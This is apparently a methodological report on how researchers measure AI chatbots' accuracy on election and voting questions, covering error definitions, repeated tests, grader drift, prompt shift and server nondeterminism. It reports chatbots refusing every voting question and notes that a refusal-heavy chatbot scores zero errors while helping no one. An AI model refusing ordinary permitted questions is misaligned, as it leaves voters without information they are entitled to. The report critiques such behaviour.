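| AI Democracy Projects, January 2024 | 5 | Voting and election administration | 51% inaccurate according to most raters | 63% inaccurate according to at least one rater | Angwin and colleagues |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | 4 | Elections | Nearly 36% with a factual error | 90% with a fault in accuracy, bias or sources | Bloomberg |
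| ISD, June 2026, English | 6 | Voting rules in ten states | 12% outdated or inaccurate | 29% including incomplete answers | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| Brennan Center, August 2026 | several | Election conspiracy theories | 32.5% with a factual error | none | Mundo Now |
| IFPG, October 2026, all questions | 7 | Races, candidates and voting | 5.1% with a clear factual error | 10.9% including misleading claims | NPR |
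| IFPG, October 2026, voting logistics | 7 | How to vote | 5.9% able to mislead a voter | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate | NPR |
| Forum AI, second study of 2026 | 8 | Candidates and voting | Almost 40% with a factual error | none | AFP |
| Demos, 2026 | several | Three Scottish constituencies | 34% of questions drew misinformation | none | Anchor Change |

### What counts as an error

When a test has both a narrower and a broader count, the two cover the same answers and differ only in what they count as an error. Forum AI's May figure rises from 36% to 90% when it includes political slant and poor sources. The 36% is more relevant to a voter who wants to know a deadline, although it also includes errors unrelated to deadlines.

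The AI Democracy Projects got figures 12 points apart using the same definition and the same experts' judgments of the same answers. The gap came only from whether one expert or most of them had to object.

Many tests count an answer as wrong if it contains at least one factual error, which makes long answers more likely to fail. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's factual claims are false and the errors fall at random. An answer with five claims would have about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims about a 33% chance. Angwin and colleagues found that inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones. A company could therefore lower its chatbot's error rate on these tests by making answers more concise, even if each claim were as unreliable as before.

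Some tests count questions rather than answers. Demos's 34% may mean that about a third of all answers contained misinformation, or that at least one service gave misinformation on about a third of the questions. The second reading would imply a much lower error rate per answer. If five services each had an independent 8% chance of error on each question, at least one would be wrong on about 34% of the questions.

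Refusals also complicate error rates. In 2024, GPT-4 scored well on where to vote in a given zip code because it declined to list polling places and linked to official sites. Gemini often listed addresses, and it was wrong for six of the seven zip codes. That same year, Copilot and Gemini refused to answer any of the voting questions reporters tried, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to questions about how to vote*. A chatbot that refuses everything has an error rate of zero but helps no one, so testers should report refusals separately, as in ISD's coding scheme.

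Two of the 2026 tests nearly agree when compared using the same definition of error. ISD and IFPG both reported the share of answers about voting that were outdated or inaccurate. ISD found 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, while IFPG, which also asked in both languages, found 13.9%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the tests took place four months apart and had only some chatbots in common. Still, it suggests that roughly one answer in seven is a more reasonable summary for such questions than 5% or 40%.

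The gap between IFPG's 5.1% and Forum AI's almost 40% is harder to explain, since both are shares of answers with at least one factual error. A different balance of voting and candidate questions cannot explain it, because even on voting questions, only 13.9% of the answers in IFPG's test were outdated or inaccurate. A worse selection of chatbots cannot explain it on its own either. The highest error rate on voting questions that NPR reported from IFPG's data was Claude's, at about one in three, and Forum AI's average over eight models was higher than that.

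The remaining explanations are harder questions within each category, stricter grading, or both. IFPG counted only clear errors, and CyberScoop reported similarly low rates of 7–8% in 2025 from States United, a nonprofit that counted only verifiable factual errors. The simplest way to find out which explanation is right would be for each organization to grade a few hundred of the other's answers. Researchers could start with the AI Democracy Projects, which published all their answers and ratings, and ISD, which shares its data with researchers on request.

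### Which questions, states and chatbots

ISD deliberately chose states with recent changes in the law, pending lawsuits or a history of disputes. It warns that its results reflect these higher-risk places and do not estimate performance across the country. Even within its sample, 7% of answers about Georgia were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 28% for Ohio. A test of ten states like Georgia would have found a much lower overall error rate.

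IFPG's choice of battleground races may have had the opposite effect. Journalists write a great deal about such races, which gives chatbots more to find, but campaigns also publish more material designed to influence chatbots. Chatbots may have done worse on the Scottish election because it received too little attention. Anchor Change suggests that the companies had not given it high priority. NewsGuard's late October test is an extreme case of selection, since it covered a single fabricated allegation and could not give an error rate for election questions in general.

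An average across chatbots also depends on which chatbots it includes. ISD asked each of its six chatbots the same number of questions, so DeepSeek counts as much as ChatGPT in the 29% average, regardless of how many Americans use each. On ordinary English questions, ChatGPT gave faulty or incomplete answers 11% of the time, Gemini 16%, and the other four between 34% and 39%, so the average doesn't match the error rate of any single chatbot.

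News reports sometimes use the worst result instead of the average. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides with error rates "as high as 48 percent." ISD could similarly have used its worst result as its headline figure: 62% of Meta AI's answers in Spanish were not accurate and complete.

The tests agree more on how some chatbots rank than on their error rates. ChatGPT did considerably better than Claude in ISD's test and in IFPG's, as GPT-4 had done in 2024. Grok's rank varied more. It was the worst of the four in Forum AI's May study, with errors in almost 52% of its election answers according to Infobae, but it came third of six in ISD's English results.

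### One run or several

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In 2024 CBS News asked ChatGPT for North Carolina's mail-ballot deadline and got a wrong answer. When reporters repeated the question days later, one computer and one phone showed the right deadline while another phone still showed the wrong one. A tester who asked only once would have recorded an error rate of either 0% or 100% for that question, depending on the device.

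Asking each question once can still give a good estimate of the overall error rate, because chance differences between a chatbot's answers to the same question largely cancel out over many questions. A tester who can grade 900 answers usually learns more about the average from new questions than from repeating old ones. Repetition is necessary for measuring how often a chatbot gets a particular question wrong, such as whether it misstates the Arizona deadline every time or only half the time.

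A single run makes comparisons between chatbots less certain. ChatGPT led Gemini by eight answers out of 150 in ISD's English results, and another run could narrow or reverse that lead. ISD says such differences are indicative rather than exact.

The 900 English answers are also less informative than 900 independent ones would be, because the chatbots often fail on the same questions. If the answers were independent, the margin of error around the 29% would be about three percentage points either way. If all six chatbots always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be 150 and the margin about seven points. The true margin is somewhere in between, though this assumes ISD's questions were a random sample of those it could have asked.

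### Developer interface or consumer app

Most large tests use a developer interface, while voters mostly use an app or a website, where the company may add filters, election safeguards and its own instructions to the model. ISD says the answers it collected may therefore differ from what a voter would see.

Since the first tests, companies have objected that researchers test developer interfaces instead of consumer apps. In 2024 Meta called the AI Democracy Projects' analysis "meaningless" because it had used Llama 2, a model for developers. Meta said it had put the same questions to its consumer product, Meta AI, and most of the replies directed users to official sources. Angwin and colleagues answered that other companies build apps on developer interfaces, so voters may use the same models without knowing it. That is a fair reason to test them, but it doesn't show that the companies' own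 apps have the same error rates.

Anthropic's objection to IFPG's 2026 study was narrower and concerned only safeguards that may have been inactive in the developer interface. IFPG responded with its internal comparison of the developer interface and the website, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many answers it compared. Claude was wrong on about a third of voting questions. If the website's error rate were, say, 25%, IFPG would have needed around 500 independent answers from each route to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

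The two sides may also be talking about different things. In 2024 Anthropic planned a pop-up that would send people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan site with voting information, and said it would not appear through the developer interface. The pop-up doesn't correct the chatbot's answer, so a grader who reads only the answers would find them equally bad with or without it. But a voter who followed the link would be better off. To measure that benefit, a tester would have to record everything on the screen and find out how many people click the link.

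The dispute matters more for Claude's reputation than for IFPG's overall finding. If Claude's website had made no errors, the share of outdated or inaccurate answers would have fallen from 13.9% to about 9%, assuming all seven services contributed the same number of voting answers.

### A list without weights

None of these tests weighted the questions by how often people ask them, so they would measure only the error rate on the tester's list even if the grading were perfect and each question were run many times in the consumer app.

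ISD's average weights its 150 state-question pairs equally. "Will my ballot be hand-counted in Arizona?" therefore counts as much as a question about when to register there, which far more people presumably ask. The officials who advised ISD could confirm that voters ask such questions, but not how often they ask a chatbot. IFPG used real voter questions, which makes the wording more realistic, but such a list represents the query mix only if common questions appear on it more often than rare ones.

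The testers could hardly have done better with public data. The companies' published usage records don't separate questions about registration deadlines from questions about ballot signatures, so nobody can use them to reweight ISD's results to match what voters ask.

The missing weights matter most during an event. Few people ask in June how to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but in the days after an election it may be the only question left for voters whose ballots officials have set aside. Seven of the 12 answers ISD collected to the Arizona version were outdated or inaccurate. The question makes up less than 1% of the overall figure, but it could be a large share of the voting questions Arizonans ask that week.

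The chatbots and the rules also change after a test ends. ISD collected its answers in June, published them in September, and describes them as a snapshot. Arizona had moved its primary from August to 21 July only a few months before the test, and Meta AI still gave the old date. According to Anchor Change, OpenAI planned to use voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works in ChatGPT that fall. If the arrangement worked, ISD's June error rate for ChatGPT was too high by the time most people were asking how to vote.

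## Repeated tests before and during an event

ISD's results from June can't show whether the chatbots were better or worse by November. To find out, a tester has to ask the same questions again. Reusing them also makes a change easier to detect, because a new set might happen to be harder.

In an invented example, a chatbot gets 100 of 500 questions wrong in June and 130 of 500 wrong in October, a rise from 20% to 26%. If the tester drew up a new list for October, the margin of error around the six-point rise would be about five points either way. If the list stayed the same, only the questions whose result changed would matter. With n questions, of which b went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the margin is approximately:

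1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b is 40 and c is 10, the margin is less than three points. With separate lists, the tester would need almost four times as many questions for the same precision.

Even when the list of questions stays the same, the error rate can rise because the facts, the system or the grading changed. Telling these causes apart takes further comparisons.

### Telling a changed system from a changed world

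In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 prompts. One version was the plain question, and the other 21 added text such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning." The study cost about $33,500, not counting credits that OpenAI and Google donated.

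The questions were of three types:

- 158 had answers that should stay the same throughout the campaign, such as the date of the election or a candidate's voting record before 2024.
- 415 had answers that could follow events, such as which candidate voters trusted more on the economy.
- Another 32, which came on top of the 573, had nothing to do with the election. They came from existing tests of mathematics, general knowledge and medicine, and served as a baseline.

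Eight of the models had no internet access. The researchers also tested three of these with a Google search tool. The twelfth model, from Perplexity, had search built in. A model without internet access cannot learn about a debate or a court ruling, so if its answers shift, the cause must be in the system or in the way the tester uses it.

Together, the question types and the two kinds of model narrow down the cause of a shift:

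| Answers that shift | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All three types of question | A general change to the model, or a change in the tester's own setup |
| Both types of election question, but not the baseline | A change in how the company handles elections |
| Only questions that follow events, and only in models with web search | Events, or the web pages that report them |
| Only questions that follow events, in a model without web search | A change in the system that affects some topics more than others |

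### What shifted in 2024

Most of the answers were too varied to compare directly, so Cen and colleagues used software to turn each one into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They then measured how far each answer was from the same model's average answer to that question, and found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts. The method detects changes in the answers but doesn't measure whether they became more or less accurate.

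The abrupt shift in GPT-4o's answers on 2 October was easy to explain, because OpenAI had just moved the model to a new version. The researchers found no clear cause for the shift on 3 September, when several Claude and GPT models changed at once but Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. Two competing companies would seldom change their models on the same day, so the study's own software may have caused the shift. The study's Perplexity model also changed version on 3 September, so the researchers may have been editing their setup.

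In another unexplained shift, on 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed on questions whose answers could depend on events, but not on those with fixed answers. The shift appeared in the version without internet access, which counts against campaign news as the direct cause, even though the types of question affected would suggest it. The study also used a dated release of the model, which should not have changed. Cen and colleagues suggest that companies may have adjusted their safeguards in response to debates or scandals, in which case an event could alter the answers of a model that has no information about it.

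Answers also varied from day to day without any lasting shift, even though the researchers had chosen the setting that should make a model answer identically each time. Gemini 1.0 Pro varied much more than Claude 3 Haiku. A tester who takes one measurement before an event and one during it could mistake this variation for an effect of the event. Repeating the test several times in the ordinary period would show how much the results normally vary.

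At least one shift probably came from how the study collected answers. To save money, the researchers capped every answer at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. In mid-October, GPT-4o with web search began to hit this limit more often, so more of its answers stopped before reaching the point.

These shifts may be a poor guide to accuracy. For example, after 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began its replies to a question about the popular vote with an apology, which it had not done before. It also described the nominations of Harris and Trump as "not confirmed", although Harris had been the Democratic nominee since early August. The wording had changed, but the replies still lacked current information about who was running.

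All 12 models date from before July 2024 and are now several generations old. None reasoned at length before answering, as some later models do, and most had no web search. The researchers also used developer interfaces, because the consumer apps limited the number of questions and adapted answers to earlier chats. The size of the shifts in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about chatbots in 2026, but the design would work just as well today. The answers are public, so someone could still grade the responses to questions with a known correct answer and find out whether accuracy changed.

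### When the second round differs from the first

The nonprofit States United measured accuracy in two rounds. Its report *AI and Elections* (2026) found that 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error in September and October 2025. In January and February 2026, it found no errors in 402 answers. Even if the true error rate was not quite zero, this looks like a large improvement in about four months.

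However, the two rounds differed in their states and questions as well as their dates. The first covered six states with three basic questions: how to register, when the primary is and when the general election is. The second covered only three of those states, Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, but used eight types of question, including how to vote by mail and who was running.

ChatGPT's 8.2% error rate is 23 wrong answers out of 281. If the errors were spread evenly across the six states, about half came from the three that stayed in the test, and ChatGPT probably did improve if those errors disappeared. If nearly all of them came from the three dropped states, Nevada, North Carolina and Wisconsin, ChatGPT may hardly have improved. The fairest comparison would use only the three basic questions in the three states that both rounds covered. Even then, the questions may have become easier,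 because more websites would have listed the 2026 dates by January than in the previous autumn.

Around 2 February, during the second round, Google AI also began to answer election questions with a list of links instead of a written summary. Summaries had averaged about 225 words, while the new responses contained nine words apart from the links. At least 79 of the 402 responses, about a fifth, took this form. A list of links makes almost no claims, so it is unlikely to be inaccurate. The change therefore helped Google AI reach a perfect score without improving its ability to answer the questions. ChatGPT continued to write full answers, so the format cannot explain its result.

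States United noticed the change partly because its researchers collected answers over several weeks. Summaries came back on 10–12 February and again on the 19th before the links returned. A tester who visited only on the 11th would have seen nothing unusual. In spot checks, other topics still got written summaries on days when election questions got only links, which suggests the change applied mainly to elections. These checks served the same purpose as the baseline questions in the 2024 study.

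When States United asked Google AI why its format had changed, the answer listed accuracy, publishers' concerns and higher profits from AI search. This is weak evidence about Google's reasons, since a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without any information about what its maker decided.

A change in refusals can distort a trend in the opposite direction. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false news claims in 18% of test responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. But The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that refusals fell from 31% to zero over the same year, as the chatbots gained web search.

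If every response either repeated the claim, rejected it or declined to answer, the chatbots rejected 51% of the claims in 2024 and 65% in 2025. They gave more false answers and more correct ones. Excluding refusals, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, an increase of about a third.

The claims may also have been harder in the second year, since NewsGuard drew them from recent news rather than from a fixed list. Its June 2025 audit (NewsGuard, 2025) included claims about the war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. Using recent news keeps the claims relevant, but nobody can tell how much of a change between audits comes from the chatbots and how much from the claims.

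### Why fresh events are harder

On Tuesday 20 October 2026, a newly created account on X posted two fake videos accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. Researchers attributed them to a Russian operation they call Storm-1516. According to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos about 12 hours later, and it drew roughly 857,000 views within a day. Lead Stories published a fact check, *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), on 21 October.

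Google's AI Overview and Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated this allegation to NewsGuard, but cited fact-checkers when AFP tested them later. Google told AFP that its systems had "quickly updated" to show the latest reporting. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available when NewsGuard asked, and that Copilot identified the claim as fabricated once there was more.

Microsoft's explanation is plausible for the first day. It would be much less plausible if NewsGuard ran its test several days later, when fact checks were easy to find. AFP says only that the episode took place in late October. The two tests also came from different organizations, which may have worded their questions differently. If one tester had asked the same question every few hours from 20 October, the answers would show how long each chatbot took to correct itself.

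People are likely to ask about such a claim while it is spreading, before most corrections appear. In an invented example, a chatbot gets a question wrong 80% of the time on the first day and 10% of the time on each of the next six. A tester who asks equally often every day would report an error rate of 20%. But if half of the week's users asked on the first day, 45% of the week's users would have received a wrong answer.

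A shortage of reliable pages can cause errors even without a deliberate campaign. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a small study from 2025, attributes the fact that chatbots sometimes cite Kremlin-linked websites to gaps in the available information rather than to Russian efforts to flood the web with text for AI models. If there are few reliable pages on a topic, a chatbot that searches for it will find the unreliable ones.

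Anyone can exploit such a gap. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website claiming to be a world-class competitive hot dog eater. By the next day, ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim. Presumably no other website had covered the subject.

In the Talarico case, chatbots stopped repeating the claim soon after someone published a correction, but this doesn't always happen. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims, which suggests that a lack of sources isn't the only problem.

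Chatbots do better on average with somewhat older falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR published its results at the end of August, so fact-checkers had probably had weeks or months to check most of them. The chatbots could have done much worse on the day each story appeared.

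When a rule such as a deadline changes, the problem is often that years of official leaflets, news articles and help pages give the old version, while only a few pages give the new one. This would explain why most chatbots in ISD's test gave Arizona's old limit for fixing a ballot signature.

Lists of candidates can go out of date within days. In States United's second round, every written answer about who was running for governor of Arizona left out at least one declared candidate. At least nine people had declared by then, and others could still enter the race. For Pennsylvania, 44% of written answers left out at least one declared candidate. The researchers classified these answers as incomplete rather than inaccurate, so they did not count them in the error rate, which was zero.

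### When the grader gets stricter

Graders can also change between rounds. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. A voter can prefer one answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, so the quality of the models should not have changed.

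For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared among people who voted repeatedly over a month or more, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain it. People who joined later were stricter from their first recorded vote. Better models had most likely raised everyone's expectations.

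Chen and colleagues also looked at 18 of the fixed models individually. Seventeen seemed to have become significantly worse, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. To correct for the stricter voters, the researchers estimated the monthly change for each model using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, so nearly all of the apparent worsening was common to the models and came from the voting rather than from any individual model.

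At 1.40 points a month, drift would add about four points to an error rate over the three months between a summer test and an election. The drift in election tests is probably smaller, because a registration deadline is right or wrong regardless of what voters expect from AI. But graders also have to decide whether an answer is misleading or omits something important, and a team that has spent months looking for such faults may notice more of them. If a language model does the grading, its maker may update it between rounds.

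Voters' preferences between two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model did not trend up or down, even as voters rejected both answers more often. Comparing two chatbots in the same week is therefore safer than comparing one chatbot's scores in July and October.

For election tests, the simplest way to correct for changes in grading is to save some graded answers from the first round and mix them into later rounds without telling the graders. Suppose graders marked 15 of 100 saved answers wrong in July and 19 of the same answers wrong in October. If the error rate on new answers rose from 14% to 20%, about four of the six points would come from stricter grading. With only 100 saved answers, this estimate is rough.

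The graders must judge the saved answers against the facts as they stood in July. Otherwise, an answer that became wrong because a law changed would make the grading look stricter. Chen and colleagues also recommend fixed pairs of prompts and answers as a stricter reference than fixed models. The unexplained shifts in Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 support this advice, since even a dated version of a model may behave differently from month to month.

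### Questions that an event creates

A fixed list can only measure how chatbots handle questions that someone thought of in advance. The questions in the 2024 study were originally about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Biden withdrew on 21 July, and the researchers added Kamala Harris two days later. They kept the Biden questions to keep comparing answers over time, although few voters would still have needed to know his chances in November. Their list did not include the question that Grok got wrong, which was whether states could still change the names on the ballot.

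The same thing happened in October 2026. No list from the summer could have included the Talarico video or the fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) describes the newscast. A tester who kept to the summer list could have reported a steady error rate throughout the week when chatbots repeated the claim about Talarico.

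Open questions help a little. Cen and colleagues asked every day whether any recent events might affect the election, so the question stayed the same while the correct answer changed. But such a question doesn't show what a chatbot would tell someone who has just seen a particular video.

A better approach is to keep the fixed list, add a dated batch of new questions each week, and report a separate error rate for each. The fixed list shows whether the chatbot has changed, and the new questions show how it handles what people have just started asking. Averaging the two rates would make the chatbot seem to get worse whenever the tester added difficult questions.

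New questions have no earlier result to compare with, so testers can compare questions of the same age. If a chatbot repeated four of ten new false claims in August and four of ten in October, each tested on the day it appeared, it handled new claims about equally well in both months.

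## Experiments that vary the date, the users or the server load

In an experiment, researchers vary one condition and hold most others fixed, so they can attribute any difference in the results to it. They have done this with the date of the questions and with the people who wrote them. The evidence on server load is weaker because outsiders can't control the traffic on a company's servers. None of the studies below used questions about how to vote.

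### Old and new questions for the same model

For *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) assembled 12 sets of tasks in which every item has a date. The tasks include answering questions about news articles, classifying patents and finding the cause of a software flaw. They gave these tasks to 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. Six of the models can also reason at length before answering, and the paper counts that mode as a separate model, for a total of 19. None could search the web.

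The date is that of the news article or patent, not the day the researchers tested the model. Each model stayed the same throughout, so if it did worse on patents from 2020 than on patents from 2010, an update can't be the reason. The newer patents may have been harder, or the conventions for classifying them may have changed.

The researchers then compared two ways to predict the next score: the average of all earlier scores and the most recent score alone. In an invented example, a model scores 80%, 78%, 76%, 74% and 72% in five successive years and 70% in the sixth. As a prediction for the sixth year, the five-year average of 76% is six points too high, while the fifth year's 72% is only two points too high. If the scores had varied randomly around 76%, the average would usually have been the better prediction because it smooths out chance variation. The comparison therefore shows whether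 scores are drifting or varying by chance.

The table shows the average prediction error in percentage points.

| Prediction based on | Next year's score | Next month's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Most recent score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Straight line through earlier scores | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, an AI forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

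Using the most recent score instead of the average reduced the error by 35% for yearly predictions and 20% for monthly ones. Scores therefore drift, and a result becomes less useful as it ages.

The gain is smaller for monthly scores, probably because each rests on fewer items. The news set, for example, has only about 108 questions a month. Exponential smoothing deals with this by updating a running estimate each month:

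new estimate = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous estimate

Here α is between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to the latest score. With α at 0.5, a score of 70% changes an estimate of 80% to 75%. This weighted estimate worked better than the latest score alone for months but not for years.

Extending a straight line through the earlier yearly scores predicted later scores less accurately than repeating the last one, and trends often failed to continue. A tester who sees a chatbot's error rate fall by two points between June and August has little reason to expect another two-point drop by October.

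Predictions got steadily worse as the scores got older, with no sudden cutoff in their usefulness. The effect was stronger on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of dated programming problems, where a month's score differed from the next month's by about 8 points on average, and from the score a year later by about 19. Some of the problems appeared online before the models finished training, so the models may have seen the solutions. But even when Thomas and colleagues used only problems published after each model's training data ended, the most recent score had a 39% smaller error than the average.

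These results suggest that an election test a few months old has an extra error of between a fraction of a point and several points. The low end would be much smaller than the differences caused by grading. But the experiments measured gradual change, not a sudden change such as a new court ruling.

Newer questions are not always harder. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna. Both did better on questions about later news articles and worse at matching citations in later scientific papers. The news articles date from 2007 to 2020, long before GPT-5.6 came out, so the improvement doesn't show that the models keep up with current events. One guess is that the web contains more text about later years. In the citation task, the model has to choose from all the works that a paper cites, so another guess is that later papers have longer reference lists,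 which would make the task harder.

Much of the monthly change was common to all 19 models, which means the material often became easier or harder for all of them at once. When the researchers removed the part of the prediction error that the models shared, the advantage of the latest monthly score over the average fell from 20% to 3%.

Election testers could use this by keeping an open model on their own computer, never updating it, and giving it the same new questions as the chatbots each week. If the old model and the chatbots all did worse in the same week, the questions were probably harder. The comparison would work only for questions the old model could in principle answer, not for those about rules that had changed since its training.

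Relying on old scores can also produce an outdated ranking. In a task of sorting scientific papers by title, one of Meta's Llama models had the best average score over all earlier years for each of the 11 years tested, but a Qwen model from Alibaba did best in 10 of those 11 years. Pooling several years of election tests could similarly lead someone to recommend a chatbot that others had since overtaken.

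### Prompts from other months, groups and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, varied the prompts that a model learned from. Their method, LENS, uses 479,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, the public collection whose users are unlike those of most chatbots. They divided the prompts by date, by type of user (how early people started and how often they wrote) and by location. They then made 192 pairs, each matching a training set with a test set from a later period, another group or another place.

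To measure how different two sets of prompts are, they mainly used a score called MAUVE, which other researchers had developed to compare machine-written text with human writing. It works as follows:

1. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It sorts the prompts from both sets into clusters of similar ones.
3. It calculates what share of each set falls in each cluster.
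4. It compares both sets of shares, P and Q, with blends of the two.

The third step produces two query mixes, with categories that the software has drawn. The blends in the fourth step have the form:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes from Q to P. For each blend, the software measures how far P and Q are from it and converts each distance to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means no distance. These pairs form a curve, and the area under it is the MAUVE score. Two identical mixes score 1, and mixes with almost nothing in common score close to 0.

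Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average. Prompts from different user groups scored 0.61, prompts from different periods 0.54, and prompts from different places only 0.05.

A score like this could easily stay high when an election changes what users ask. In the invented example at the start of this report, the MAUVE score comparing the two weeks would be above 0.99 with the usual settings, even though wrong voting answers rise about sevenfold. LENS compared samples of 1,000 prompts, and in samples of that size from the example, the number of voting questions would rise from one to five.

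To see how such differences affect answers, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example was a WildChat prompt with the answer OpenAI's model had given. They trained each model separately on each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 fine-tuned models.

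The experiment then compared each of these models with a second model trained from the same base model, but on prompts that matched the test, for example prompts from the same city. For each pair, both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or called a tie.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
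| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's summary describes the result as large performance drops, with a "73% average loss". This number is the average of the three loss rates in the table, and it doesn't mean that 73% of the answers were wrong or that the models became 73% worse. GPT-4o was told to consider helpfulness, depth, creativity and detail as well as accuracy, so a model could lose every comparison without making a factual error.

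The baseline for the loss rate is about 50%, because two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. The models trained on older prompts lost 54% of theirs, a small disadvantage that tended to grow as the training prompts got older.

The results for user groups are harder to interpret. Measured by MAUVE, prompts from different groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate across groups was about twice as high. The experiment's design may explain part of the difference. In the comparisons across time, the rival model learned from all prompts up to the test period, including many from the same period as the other model's prompts. In the comparisons across groups or places, it learned only from the matching group or place.

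Repetition could be another reason, since Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent prompts built from the same template. A model that has learned from dozens of these has an advantage on the next one. Even so, a win rate of 1–2% is surprisingly low for models that all learned from OpenAI's answers. It would be useful to know whether human judges agree with GPT-4o.

The experiment provides little evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini, whose makers train much larger models on far more varied material. It is more relevant to specialized systems. For example, an election office might fine-tune a small model on questions residents had asked in a local election, and an office in another state might then adopt it. The second office would need to test the model on its own residents' questions and check the facts as well as the style of the answers.

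### How load can change the wording

In both of these experiments, the researchers controlled what they varied. Researchers studying server load have mostly had to infer its effects from outside or rely on what companies disclose.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains one way other users' traffic can change an answer. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can make the chip add the same numbers in a different order, and because the chip rounds as it adds, the total can change slightly.

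Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230, each addition gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are usually tiny. But a language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change the choice, and the rest of the answer continues from a different token.

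To measure this, the company's researchers asked an open Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They set the model to always choose the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time, but they got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city.

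The researchers then changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions. All 1,000 answers came out the same, which is good evidence that batching had caused the variation. The change also made the software slower. In a separate speed test with 1,000 shorter answers, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of the serving software SGLang have since adopted the same approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Testers can therefore remove this source of variation when they run open models themselves, but not when they test a company's chatbot.

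Batching may also explain some of the day-to-day variation in the 2024 election study by Cen and colleagues, who used the same setting.

Thinking Machines Lab counted different answers but didn't measure whether any were worse. There is no obvious reason why rounding should favor false answers. If a chatbot were almost equally likely to give either of two registration deadlines, a busier server might switch its answer from right to wrong for some voters and from wrong to right for others. Over many questions, these changes should roughly cancel out. If 2% of questions had such near-ties, the error rate could change by at most two percentage points, and only if every change went in the same direction.

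### Bugs in routing and batching

Server faults can make answers worse as well as different. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that affected Claude in August and early September of that year.

The first sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers unintentionally made the problem worse with a routine change to how they spread traffic across the servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

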